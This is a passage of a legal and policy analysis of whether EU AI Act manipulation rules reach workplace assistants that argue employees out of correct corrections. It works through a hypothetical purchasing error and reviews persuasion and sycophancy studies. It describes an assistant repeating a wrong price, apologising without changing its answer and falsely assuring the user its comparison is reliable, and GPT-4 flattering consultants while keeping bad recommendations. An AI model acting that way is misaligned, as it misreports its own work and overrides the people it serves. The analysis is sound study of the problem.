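# Whether manipulation law covers workplace AI assistants that argue users out of corrections

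## The conduct, the people involved and the laws that might apply

A workplace AI assistant is a conversational AI system that answers employees' questions and drafts or analyses their work. It may run in its own chat window or inside the spreadsheet, mail or purchasing software that a company already has. A large language model, which is a program trained on enormous amounts of text, composes each reply from the conversation so far and any documents the user has attached. The replies are sometimes wrong, and the usual safeguard is to have someone who knows the subject check them.

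When that person tells the assistant that its output is wrong, with or without giving reasons, she has made a correction. The assistant may then change its answer or defend it. It argues her out of the correction if the correction was right and the assistant's replies lead her to drop it. This excludes a user who withdraws a mistaken objection, since she has only learned something. It also excludes a user who closes the chat and does the sum by hand, since she has kept her correction, however firmly the assistant defended its answer.

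Europe and North America both have laws against manipulation, and the EU has one that deals specifically with AI. Whether any of them covers this conduct depends at least as much on who was using the assistant and whose money was involved as on exactly what the assistant did.

### A purchase that goes wrong

In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a manufacturer with 120 employees asks the company's assistant to compare two quotations for 10,000 machined parts. Supplier A charges €41 a part, or €410,000 in total. Supplier B charges €46 a part, or €460,000 in total, and its quotation also lists a price of €38 for much larger orders. The assistant uses the €38 price, calculates B's total as €380,000 and reports that B is €30,000 cheaper. B is actually €50,000 more expensive.

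She notices that B's price is wrong and says so, and the assistant replies with more tables, all calculated from €38. When she points to the line with the €46, the assistant apologises for the confusion but keeps its ranking. She objects a third time, and it assures her that the comparison is sound and that she can rely on it. The tables look thorough, and she half believes that she has misread the discount terms. She gives in and recommends B, the firm places the order, and the invoices come to €460,000.

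The firm has paid €50,000 too much. (The assistant's error was larger, €80,000, but nobody ever offered the parts at €380,000, so the firm did not lose that sum.)

The replies follow the order researchers saw when consultants challenged GPT-4, as Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. It is less clear how typical this pattern is of assistants in general. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) put 13 models through 1,000 scenarios each and had an AI judge score the conversations for 15 manipulation strategies. One of the 15 was doubling down after the user points out an error, and the judge never found it. Obfuscation, which makes a matter less clear without denying any fact, averaged between 2 and 3 on a ten-point scale. That absence of doubling down deserves somewhat less weight because another language model played the user, each conversation lasted only four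 turns, and the scenarios covered life plans, emotional support and shopping advice, where the user probably seldom had a document that settled the point. Still, it suggests that flat denial is rarer than obfuscation. The analyst's case is not quite flat denial either, since the assistant never disputes that the quotation contains a €46 figure but keeps calculating without it.

### Four things that look alike

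Four different things can produce a chat log in which the assistant kept to its answer.

The first table was an honest error, meaning a wrong output with nothing added to defend it. The word "honest" fits software badly, because a language model can't testify about what it believed. An honest error can also recur. If the assistant reads the same wrong line each time, it will return €38 three times, and each reply may be only a misreading. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that, under the European Commission's guidelines on the Act's manipulation ban, a system that produces misleading information through hallucination is not banned if the provider has warned that this can happen. The misread price and the replies that defended it therefore need separate treatment.

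If B's €38 applied to every order above 5,000 parts, the analyst would be wrong and the assistant right. Its disagreement would be justified, and she would want it to keep disagreeing. A model that gives in whenever a user objects has the opposite defect, which researchers call sycophancy, and Yue and colleagues count that as a manipulation strategy too. Persistence is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, and a rule that penalised it would push companies towards assistants that abandon correct answers.

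Persuasion is harder to classify because it can be legitimate even when it leads to a false conclusion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which works only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny. If the assistant had quoted the line with the €38 and explained why it applied that price, the explanation would have been wrong, but the analyst could have checked it against the quotation and found the threshold for large orders. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) considers a person who keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has made clear that they are unwelcome, and concludes that this is excessive but does not seem to be manipulation.

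Manipulation has no agreed definition, though the proposed definitions overlap. Akbulut and colleagues define it as influencing a decision by deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as influence that the person is not fully aware of or does not fully understand. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasizes covertness and the use of emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities. Philosophers disagree further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and notes that a minority of philosophers think no definition will work.

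The analyst's case fits these accounts unevenly:

- If manipulation has to be hidden, the fit is poor. She can see perfectly well that the assistant disagrees with her and what it recommends.
- Pressure is a weak fit as well. Three rounds of replies are tiring, but she can close the window and nothing happens to her if she does.
- Trickery does better. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who passes off bad reasons as good ones, and a fresh table calculated from the disputed price is a bad reason that looks like a good one.
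- Closest of all is an item on the encyclopedia's list of everyday tactics, making a person doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice.

The obvious difficulty is intent. Mills's manipulator knows that the reasons are bad, and Akbulut and colleagues require deliberate subversion. Nothing suggests that the assistant aimed to steer money to supplier B. Michael Klenk, another philosopher whom the encyclopedia discusses, avoids this difficulty. On his view, a manipulator influences people negligently, without regard to whether the method reveals reasons to them. Neither an apology nor an assurance reveals anything about a unit price. But this view requires someone who was negligent, and the natural candidates are the companies that trained, configured or sold the assistant. A culprit's state of mind may matter less in law than in philosophy. The law firm DLA Piper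 (2025) reads the Commission's guidelines as requiring no human intent to deceive, only that the AI system use the manipulative techniques.

One workable test for sorting the replies is whether each would have read the same whatever the quotation said. A reply that cites the line with the €38 passes on something from the document, and the analyst can check it there. "You can rely on this comparison" would read the same at any price. By that test the exchange is mixed. It starts with an error, continues with tables that look like evidence but add none, and ends in reassurance. There is a reasonable case for calling it manipulation, but that is far from certain.

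Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the damage manipulation does to a person's reasoning whether or not it succeeds, from outcome harm, which arises only if the person changes their mind and is worse off as a result. They point out that the AI Act's ban depends on outcomes. If the analyst had held out, there would have been process harm at most. The analyst gave in, but the resulting harm fell on someone else.

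### Whom the replies influenced, who lost and who gained

The AI Act classifies companies by what they do with an AI system. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change either definition, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

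"Vendor" is a commercial term for the company that sells the tool to the employer, and the Act does not define it. A vendor's legal role depends largely on whose name the product carries. In the analyst's case, the vendor sells the assistant under its own name and runs it on another company's model. That makes the vendor a provider of the assistant (a "downstream provider" in the Act) and the other company the provider of the model. A vendor that only resold another company's branded assistant would normally be a distributor. If the manufacturer had developed an assistant in-house and used it under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

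The manufacturer is the deployer, even if it does not understand or control the technology. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a deployer's "authority" as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used. They add that employees acting under a company's instructions and control are not separate deployers. The analyst is therefore neither a provider nor a deployer. The Act also covers "affected persons" located in the Union, which is the category that fits her best.

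Consumer law instead uses the terms "consumer" and "trader". *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), the EU's general law on unfair commercial practices, defines a consumer as a natural person acting for purposes outside their trade, business, craft or profession. A trader is the person or company dealing with that consumer for business purposes. US statutes define "consumer" in other ways.

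| Party | Part in the case | Did the replies influence it? | What it lost | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Developed the language model | No | Nothing | Fees for use of the model |
| Vendor | Sells the assistant to the manufacturer | No | Nothing | The subscription |
| Manufacturer | Employer, deployer and buyer of the parts | Only through the analyst | €50,000 | Nothing |
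| Analyst | Employee and user | Yes | No money so far, perhaps her standing at work | Nothing |
| Supplier A | Third party | No | A €410,000 order | Nothing |
| Supplier B | Third party | No | Nothing | A €460,000 order |

By contrast, suppose a shopper at home asks a store's chatbot which of two washing machines costs less over ten years. The chatbot gives the wrong answer and talks her out of her doubts, and she buys the more expensive one. She reads the replies, makes the decision and pays, and the store that runs the chatbot gets the money. Consumer law is usually based on an arrangement like this. The directive exists to protect consumers' economic interests, and it rests on the assumption that the person influenced is also the buyer who loses money.

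In the manufacturer's case they are different parties, and none of them fits the description. The analyst is a natural person, but she was doing her job. The manufacturer lost the money, but it is a company. Supplier B made the sale but took no part in the conversation. The vendor took part through its product, but it earns the same subscription fee whichever supplier wins. It may profit indirectly if confident answers keep customers subscribed, but that is very different from receiving the €50,000. This would change if supplier B had paid the vendor for favourable treatment, so an investigator should check for that early.

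### Which laws, and in what order

Five bodies of law might apply. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI practices that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission introduced its guidance on that ban in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), which leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. EU consumer law forbids traders to mislead consumers or put undue pressure on them, and separate rules cover dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive or manipulate users or impair their free choice. In the United States, federal and state law prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices, and some state statutes cover dark patterns by name. The law between businesses, chiefly contract and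 misrepresentation, governs what the manufacturer can recover from the vendor. Employment law governs what the manufacturer owes an analyst to whom it gave the assistant, and whether it can blame her for the loss.

These laws can apply together, so conduct that one does not cover may still be covered by another. Article 2 of the AI Act leaves EU consumer protection rules intact and allows member states to keep or adopt rules more favourable to workers where employers use AI. The same five questions apply to each law. They are best taken in order, because an early "no" can avoid a long argument about the assistant's apology.

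1. What happened? This calls for the quotations, the analyst's three corrections and the exact replies, so that the misreading stays separate from its defence.
2. Whom does the law protect? It may be any person, only a consumer, a business customer or a worker.
3. What decision did the replies affect? The analyst dropped her correction and the firm then placed an order. That order went to supplier B, not to the vendor whose assistant had argued for it.
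4. What harm followed, and to whom? There is a €50,000 loss to the firm, and possibly something less tangible to the analyst.
5. Who answers for it? The model provider, the vendor and the employer each controlled a different part of what went wrong, and a law that covers the conduct may still not reach all of them.

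## Establishing what the assistant did

A log showing that the assistant was wrong and the user gave in does not prove that the assistant argued her out of her correction. She may have run out of time, decided that another round of tables was not worth reading, or gone back to the quotation and misread it. Even if the replies changed her mind, they may have done so by ordinary persuasion rather than manipulation.

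To show manipulation, an investigator has to prove that the user's correction was right, that she dropped it, that she would have kept it had the assistant replied differently, and that the replies influenced her by some means other than evidence about the price. The investigator can usually establish the first two from the quotation and the log. The last two are harder to prove because they require comparing what happened with what she would have done after a different reply, and with what the assistant would have written had she been wrong. No log contains those comparisons, and most researchers have made at most one of them.

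### The consultants who challenged GPT-4

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz, Karim Lakhani and two colleagues, is the study closest to the analyst's situation. It examines how consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) worked with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in spring 2023. The consultants had up to an hour to advise the chief executive of a fictional clothing company on which of three brands (men's, women's or children's) to invest in. They worked from interview notes and a spreadsheet of financial data, and wrote a memo defending their choice. The experiment's designers chose a task they expected to be beyond GPT-4's abilities.

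Walsh reports that the researchers studied 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output by asking it to justify itself or by pointing out inconsistencies. They logged every exchange, a total of 4,339 prompts, and sorted the persuasive tactics in the replies into Aristotle's three categories. GPT-4 appealed to credibility (ethos) by presenting itself as a careful analyst. It apologised for an error but treated it as minor, showed its calculations, or blamed the user for not supplying financial data. It appealed to logic (logos) with comparisons and precise-looking figures, which it kept rearranging around its original conclusion. It appealed to emotion (pathos) by echoing the consultant's wording, affirming what the consultant had written, and referring to itself and the consultant as "we".

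When a consultant challenged its recommendation, GPT-4 first responded with many supporting statistics, much of them unrequested, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologized, flattered the consultant and promised to try harder, but kept the same recommendation. Further challenges drew a wider mixture of all three appeals, until the exchange resembled a sales pitch.

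For a lawyer, this coding has a weakness because it records the kind of rhetoric a reply contains, and a correct reply can contain the same rhetoric. Someone who doubts a figure wants to see the calculation, so an "appeal to logic" may be the reply she should get. It becomes suspect only when the calculation leaves out the point she raised, as the analyst's tables did.

Other accounts of the research mention 244 consultants, and Stackpole (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, gives that number for the persuasion study itself. The figures of 244 and 72 can both be correct if 244 people did the brand task with GPT-4 available and 72 of them tried to validate its output. MIT Sloan describes 244 junior associates and consultants who received the same three-brand task and could use GPT-4 as they wished. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells training on this subject, counts 132 validation attempts,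 an average of fewer than two for each of the 72. The 4,339 prompts probably came from the larger group, even though Walsh gives the number alongside the 72, because 72 people would have had to write about 60 prompts each in an hour at most, while 244 people would have written about 18 each. In either case, the 4,339 figure is the number of prompts and would be wrong to cite as the number of challenges.

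On that reading, fewer than a third of the consultants challenged GPT-4 at all. BCG's own analysts also remark in Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023) that even participants who had been told to expect wrong answers did not challenge them. The 72 therefore selected themselves. They may have been unusually sceptical, or GPT-4 may have given them unusually poor first answers.

The study also lacks a comparison that isolates the effect of GPT-4's arguing. The parent experiment (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) included a group without AI, but a comparison with that group measures the overall effect of having GPT-4, including its bad first answers. To isolate the arguing, the researchers would have had to split the users who challenged GPT-4 into two groups, showing one GPT-4's real replies and the other replies that neither argued nor conceded.

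Walsh's account also gives no count of the valid corrections that consultants dropped. In it, Randazzo says, plausibly, that people come to accept the output because it persuades them or wears them down, but he gives no number. The count can't be inferred from the final memos either. Graders marked each recommendation as correct or incorrect, but a consultant could recommend the wrong brand without ever having objected to it, or could object to a figure that was right.

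Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, doubts that the task has a correct answer. The designers did choose one, though a business case is more debatable than a unit price. Downes also suggests that a model asked to validate its answer is only imitating how people respond to that request. Lifshitz's less innocent explanation is that systems like GPT-4 are built for "adoption and stickiness". Chat logs can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same replies. A claimant will need the company's documents to prove a commercial motive.

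Downes also objects that GPT-4 is a 2023 model, which is true. The study is good evidence that an assistant can behave this way towards professionals who know their subject, but it is no evidence of how often a 2026 assistant does so.

### How newer models respond to a challenge

Researchers who test how models respond to pushback have mostly worried about the opposite fault, sycophancy, and with good reason. In a 2024 experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues, models reversed about 46% of their answers when simply asked "are you sure?".

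Some recent models are much firmer. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests models on statics, the mechanics of forces in structures such as roof trusses. Each model received a student's correct solution and a question from the student insisting that it was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work in 98.5% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 76%. All three did better at this than at solving the problems, so firmness seems to be partly separate from ability. But every challenge in this part of the test was wrong, so a model that never gave in to a challenge would do very well. The models were also defending a student's work, which may differ from defending their own.

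Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied how 14 models reply when challenged. They fixed each model's first answer to a question, then added a templated objection, ranging from mild doubt to "That's completely false." They coded each of the 32,340 replies for whether it kept the original claim, whose authority it relied on, how it treated the user socially, and what support it offered.

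The models' politeness had little to do with whether they changed their claims. They validated the user in 85% of replies, by apologising, praising her or agreeing with her, but kept their original claim in 65%. They kept it in 59% of replies with an explicit apology and 68% of those without one. Harsher wording drew more apologies, 42% under strong challenges against 22.5% under mild ones. Models openly resisted in only 2.3% of replies, which fits the absence of flat denial in *CogManip*. Alnasser and colleagues warn that users may mistake an apology for a correction and accept an answer that the model never reconsidered. Something close to this happened when the analyst pointed to the €46.

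About 96% of the first answers to factual questions were correct, but the models received templated messages saying they were mistaken regardless. Keeping the claim was therefore usually right, and the 65% should not be read as a rate of stubbornness. Answers to questions that asked for advice could not be checked for correctness in this way, and on those questions the models were most inclined to keep a recommendation when the user attacked the grounds for it.

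The averages combine models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%. The more capable models also differed from one another. The researchers used the models without documents, search tools or a commercial chat interface, so a vendor's product may behave differently from the model inside it.

A dispute about a right correction needs experiments that measure both faults, rejecting right corrections and accepting wrong ones, and a few do. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) was an early example, and it subjected models to several turns of both corrective and misleading persuasion. Two later papers disagree about the effect of telling a model it is wrong without giving a reason or another answer. In *Not One Belief* (2026), such challenges overturned correct answers and failed to repair wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026)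 reports that they can prompt genuine self-correction if the model has room to reason before it answers. If that is right, a vendor that caps reply length to save money may also be changing how the assistant treats corrections, and an investigator should ask about the setting.

A user's correction can mislead an assistant even when it comes with reasons. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) attached wrong suggested answers to problems and varied the justification. When a model had written the justification, average performance fell by 34%, compared with 11% and 7% in the other two conditions. An assistant that yields to a well-argued correction may therefore be responding to the fluency of the argument. A fair test has to include wrong corrections with good-sounding reasons.

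None of these experiments had a real user who might drop her objection, so they measure how assistants treat corrections but not how the replies affect people.

### Whether the replies change people's minds

Conversational AI can persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the humans chose their issues and prepared in advance. Most of the advantage seems to come from delivering a lot of information quickly. When the experimenters limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. GPT-4 gave the consultants a similarly large amount of information, and the analyst received hers in tables.

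Volume can also make a false claim persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it. A user's feeling that she has learned something is therefore poor evidence that she has. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less persuasive when it promoted the conspiracy. A vendor can add that instruction at little cost, but it would probably help less with an assistant that has misread a price than with one told to mislead.

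There are two reasons to be careful in applying these results to an office. First, the experimenters told the models to persuade, as did the experimenters in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which had 76,977 participants. Nobody told the analyst's assistant to win her over. Second, people in a study may not behave as they do elsewhere. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared outside them, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder to achieve. Their doubts probably apply less at work than in politics, because a campaign has to get people's attention first, whereas the analyst opened the chat herself and needed an answer. But she also had the quotation in front of her, so she could check the assistant's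 argument more easily than most people can check a political one.

People may also give in mainly because they see little point in arguing with an AI, rather than because of what it writes. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed. If these results carry over to factual disputes, some employees will drop a valid correction after almost any reply that doesn't concede, and an investigator shouldn't attribute those cases to the assistant's rhetoric.

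### A test procedure

An employer can carry out most of the steps below using its own records and access to the assistant. Only the last step requires human participants.

1. Keep the full log. It should include the exact words on both sides, the time of each message, the attached files, the model's name and version, and the standing instructions that the vendor and the employer gave it. Vendors replace models often, so the employer should ask straight away for that version to remain available.
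2. Settle independently who was right. Give the quotation to someone competent who has not seen the assistant's arguments, and have that person write down the answer before reading the log. For a unit price this takes a minute. For a forecast or a choice of brand there may be no single right answer, and the investigator can then ask only whether the assistant's reasons were true and relevant.
3. Separate new evidence from pressure. Mark every statement in the replies that adds a checkable fact about the disputed point, then mark the apologies, assurances, compliments and repeated tables. Two people should do this separately. In the work by Alnasser and colleagues, two trained coders agreed almost perfectly on whether a reply apologised, but on only 69% of replies about what had become of the claim. A plain "kept or dropped" is easier to apply consistently than a scale of partial concessions.
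4. Replay the exchange with the same version of the assistant, changing one thing at a time.
5. Compare the assistant's argument with a neutral reply, using people who have made the same right correction.

The investigator can replay the exchange by giving the assistant the same conversation up to the correction and collecting a new reply. Replies can vary from run to run, so a single replay proves little and several dozen are better. Replays are more useful when the investigator chooses carefully what to change, and *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) provides a good design for this. It starts with neutral questions that the model answers correctly, then adds unsupported pressure from the user, a document that supports a different answer, or both. When both are present, the model's original answer, the user's answer and the document's answer all differ, so the reply shows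 which one the model chose.

The analyst's exchange cannot separate the influence of her correction from that of the quotation, because both gave €46. In a replay, she could insist on €44 while the quotation still lists €46. If the assistant stays at €38, it is being stubborn. If it moves to €44, it is giving in to her, and if it moves to €46, it has gone back to the document.

Another replay keeps her words the same but changes the quotation, so that the €38 does apply to an order of 10,000 parts and her objection is wrong. If the assistant sends much the same tables and assurances in both versions, its defence does not depend on what the quotation contains. This experiment applies the previous section's test for sorting replies.

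### Does the assistant's resistance track the truth?

In a hypothetical example, an investigator collects 100 exchanges in which a user corrects an assistant. The correction is right in 50 and wrong in 50, and the users sound equally confident in all of them. She runs the exchanges on two models and counts how often each model accepts the correction.

| Model | Yields to right corrections | Yields to wrong corrections | Gap |
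|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 (90%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 70 points |
| B | 15 of 50 (30%) | 12 of 50 (24%) | 6 points |

Model A usually changes its answer when the user's correction is right and keeps it when the correction is wrong. Model B keeps its answer after most corrections, and it changes its answer only 6 percentage points more often when the correction is right than when it is wrong. With only 50 exchanges of each kind, chance could shift either model's gap by about 15 points, so B's true gap could easily be zero.

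A test that used only wrong corrections would miss the difference between models A and B. A resists 40 of the 50 wrong corrections and B resists 38, so they would look almost equally good. But A resists 5 of the right corrections, while B resists 35. The gap between the two resistance rates would be zero for a model that always yielded or one that never did, so the investigator should report both rates along with the gap.

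These figures help establish whether the analyst encountered a rare failure or the assistant's normal behaviour. They also bear on who is responsible for it. A provider or vendor that has seen results like B's will find it hard to call the behaviour unforeseeable, and one that never ran such a test may have to explain why. The figures do not measure whether any user gave in.

### Did the argument make the difference?

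To test this, the investigator gives participants the two quotations and the wrong table. Once a participant makes the right correction, she randomly assigns them to one of two groups. One group sees the assistant's actual argument, and the other sees a neutral reply, which might point out that the table uses €38, that the user's figure is €46, and that the quotation will show which applies. Because she assigns participants at random after they have objected, the two groups should be equally sceptical, which solves the problem of the self-selected consultants.

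In a second invented example, each arm has 100 users. After the assistant's argument, 40 users drop a correction that was right, and after the neutral reply, 15 do. Roughly 15 of the 40 would probably have given up anyway, because they were tired or unsure or, like Tomaino's participants, saw no point in arguing with a machine. The argument accounts for the other 25.

This helps establish what decision the replies affected, and causation generally, which the AI Act's ban on manipulation also requires. If a user gave in after the argument, the chance that they would not have done so without it is 25 in 40, or 62.5%. (It could be higher if the argument also provoked some users into keeping a correction they would otherwise have dropped.) Where a court asks whether something is more likely than not, 62.5% is barely enough. With 100 people in each arm, the plausible range is about 37% to 78%,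 so a careful opponent would ask for a larger experiment. The percentage also describes a group, and the analyst's own messages may show that she was more or less stubborn than most.

Few companies will recruit 200 people over a €50,000 loss. A regulator might, or a vendor whose assistant thousands of employees use.

Even a large difference between the arms would not prove manipulation, because an honest but mistaken explanation could have the same effect. A third arm can help separate the two. Its 100 users would see a reply that identifies the line with the €38 and explains why the assistant applied that price, but omits the repeated tables and the assurances. If about 40 of them also dropped their correction, the tables and assurances would have added little, and the case would look more like persuasion by a bad argument. If only 20 did, most of the effect would have come from the tables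 and assurances, which gave no information about the price.

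## The EU ban on manipulative AI, element by element

An investigator may be able to show that the analyst gave in because of the repeated tables and the assurances rather than an honest explanation. That might be enough to call the assistant manipulative in ordinary speech, but Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act requires considerably more. The hardest requirement to meet concerns the €50,000 loss, because a company lost the money.

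The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes one she would not otherwise have taken.
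4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group of persons, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the techniques to the behaviour, and from the behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this as a fifth condition.

The guidelines are dated 4 February 2025, when the Commission approved them in draft. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, an entry on an Italian legal website, says they were enacted in July 2025, so the final text might in principle differ. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, suggests a simpler explanation for the July date, since it says the guidelines became available in all the EU's official languages on 29 July. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still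 calls them the February 2025 guidelines and notes only that they don't cover the prohibitions the EU added in 2026. None of the three mentions any change to the passages on manipulation, but the July version is still the safer one to cite in a formal complaint.

### Why work use is not excluded

The ban doesn't require the person to be a consumer. The European Commission contrasts it with consumer law because it protects any natural person, in settings well beyond commerce. The Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity from the duties of deployers. That exemption doesn't cover the analyst, because an employee's use of a system under her employer's authority falls within the Act.

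The prohibitions apply to any AI system, including a general-purpose assistant that nobody built to influence purchasing. One of the Commission's examples is a general-purpose chatbot that uses manipulative and deceptive techniques.

The first condition is therefore easy to satisfy, because the vendor placed the assistant on the market and the manufacturer uses it. The ban applies less clearly to the company that trained the underlying model if it supplied only a model for others to build on, because the ban concerns AI systems.

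### Manipulation that nobody intended

Subliminal techniques fit this case the least well of the three kinds. The Commission's examples are mostly images and sounds too brief or faint to notice, but they include "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content so that a person misses other content. The analyst had pointed to the €46 herself, so she had not missed it, though three rounds of tables might have that effect on someone else.

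"Purposefully manipulative" is more promising but more disputed, because nobody seems to have intended the analyst to overpay. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a critique of how EU law treats generative AI, reads "purposefully" as requiring absolute proof of a manipulative purpose, which would make the ban nearly useless against behaviour that emerged in training.

The European Commission takes almost the opposite view. It defines these techniques as ones that are designed, or "objectively aim", to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. It says the ban also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. This could happen if a model's training data contains many examples of manipulation, or if the model learns manipulation through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people rate a model's replies and the developer adjusts the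 model towards the ones they prefer. If raters prefer a confident defence to a hesitant one, the model can learn to defend its answers confidently whether or not they are right.

The drafting history favours the Commission's reading. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and only systems intended to modify behaviour. After amendments from the European Parliament, the final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, and systems that distort behaviour without being intended to. It would be odd for the legislature to remove the need for intent from the third condition but restore it in the second through the word "purposefully". On the other hand, that word ought to add something to the prohibition, and "objectively aim" is the Commission's phrase, not the legislature's. The Court of Justice is free to disregard the Commission's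 phrase. Until it does, national authorities will probably follow the guidelines, so a vendor can argue for the strict reading but would be unwise to rely on it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a system whose manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" does not count as purposefully manipulative, provided that its provider has taken appropriate measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. The guidelines do not define "incidental", but the natural contrast is with behaviour the system has learned, and the replay tests described earlier can help to tell the two apart. Tables and assurances that appear only now and then can fairly be called incidental, but if they appear whenever a user objects, whatever the quotation contains, they look like a technique for ending objections, even though nobody designed them as one.

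The exemption depends on whether the vendor took appropriate measures as well as on how often the behaviour occurs. A vendor that never tested how its assistant responds when users correct it accurately would struggle to show that it had taken such measures, however rare the behaviour was.

The exemption could be challenged because it comes from the guidelines and does not appear in the text of Article 5(1)(a). By contrast, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the ban on AI-generated sexualised images that the EU added in 2026 applies where the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safety measures in place. A court could infer that the legislature writes precautions into a prohibition when it wants them to be a defence.

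### When a wrong answer becomes a deceptive one

The analyst probably has a stronger case under deception. The European Commission lists deceptive techniques separately from purposefully manipulative ones, so on its reading "purposefully" does not apply to deceptive techniques. The English text of the Act, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", allows either reading. The Commission defines deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. Here too, the system may have learned the technique without anyone wanting it to.

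The assistant's total of €380,000 for supplier B was false and misled her. But generative AI often makes mistakes, and a ban on every misleading error would remove every assistant from the market. The Commission therefore makes an allowance for hallucination, which it describes as a technical flaw that leads a system to generate fabricated or incorrect information its developers did not intend.

This allowance is narrower than the Future of Privacy Forum's summary suggests, because warning users is only part of it. The Commission writes that a system which incidentally hallucinates "may not be considered" to deploy deceptive techniques. This applies particularly if the provider has properly informed users of the system's limitations and built in safeguards to minimise such errors, and if the system is neither intended for nor deployed in sensitive contexts where serious harm is likely, such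 as health, education or elections. Buying machined parts is not on that list, though the list is only illustrative.

So the first table is very likely outside the ban. The replies that followed are harder to classify. The vendor would say they were one hallucination repeated, because the assistant kept reading the wrong line and everything else followed from that. The analyst would answer that the error stopped being incidental when she pointed to the right line. An apology followed by an unchanged ranking suggests that the assistant has reconsidered when it has not. "You can rely on this comparison" is also false, but unlike a wrong price, it concerns whether she needs to check.

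She has the stronger argument about the assurance, though the vendor has the stronger one about the tables. The assurance also undermines the vendor's main defence, because a general notice that AI can make mistakes is not much use to someone the assistant has just told that this particular comparison contains none.

The analyst's knowledge that she was talking to software does not settle the matter. The Commission regards labelling chatbots as a way to reduce the risk of deception, but adds in a footnote that deceptive techniques may still distort behaviour despite the labels. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, is more sceptical, citing evidence that labels can deepen users' trust in a system. Krook writes about therapeutic chatbots, whose users are often emotionally attached to them. People do not form that attachment to a purchasing tool, so the point applies only partly here.

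### Persuasion, and knowing that it is happening

Material distortion, a concept from consumer law, means more than a minor influence. The European Commission interprets "appreciably impairing" as substantially reducing a person's ability to make an informed and autonomous decision. An informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. The analyst knew her options because she had both quotations, but she did not know that the price had not been rechecked for the new tables, or that the assistant might defend a figure the same way whether it was right or wrong.

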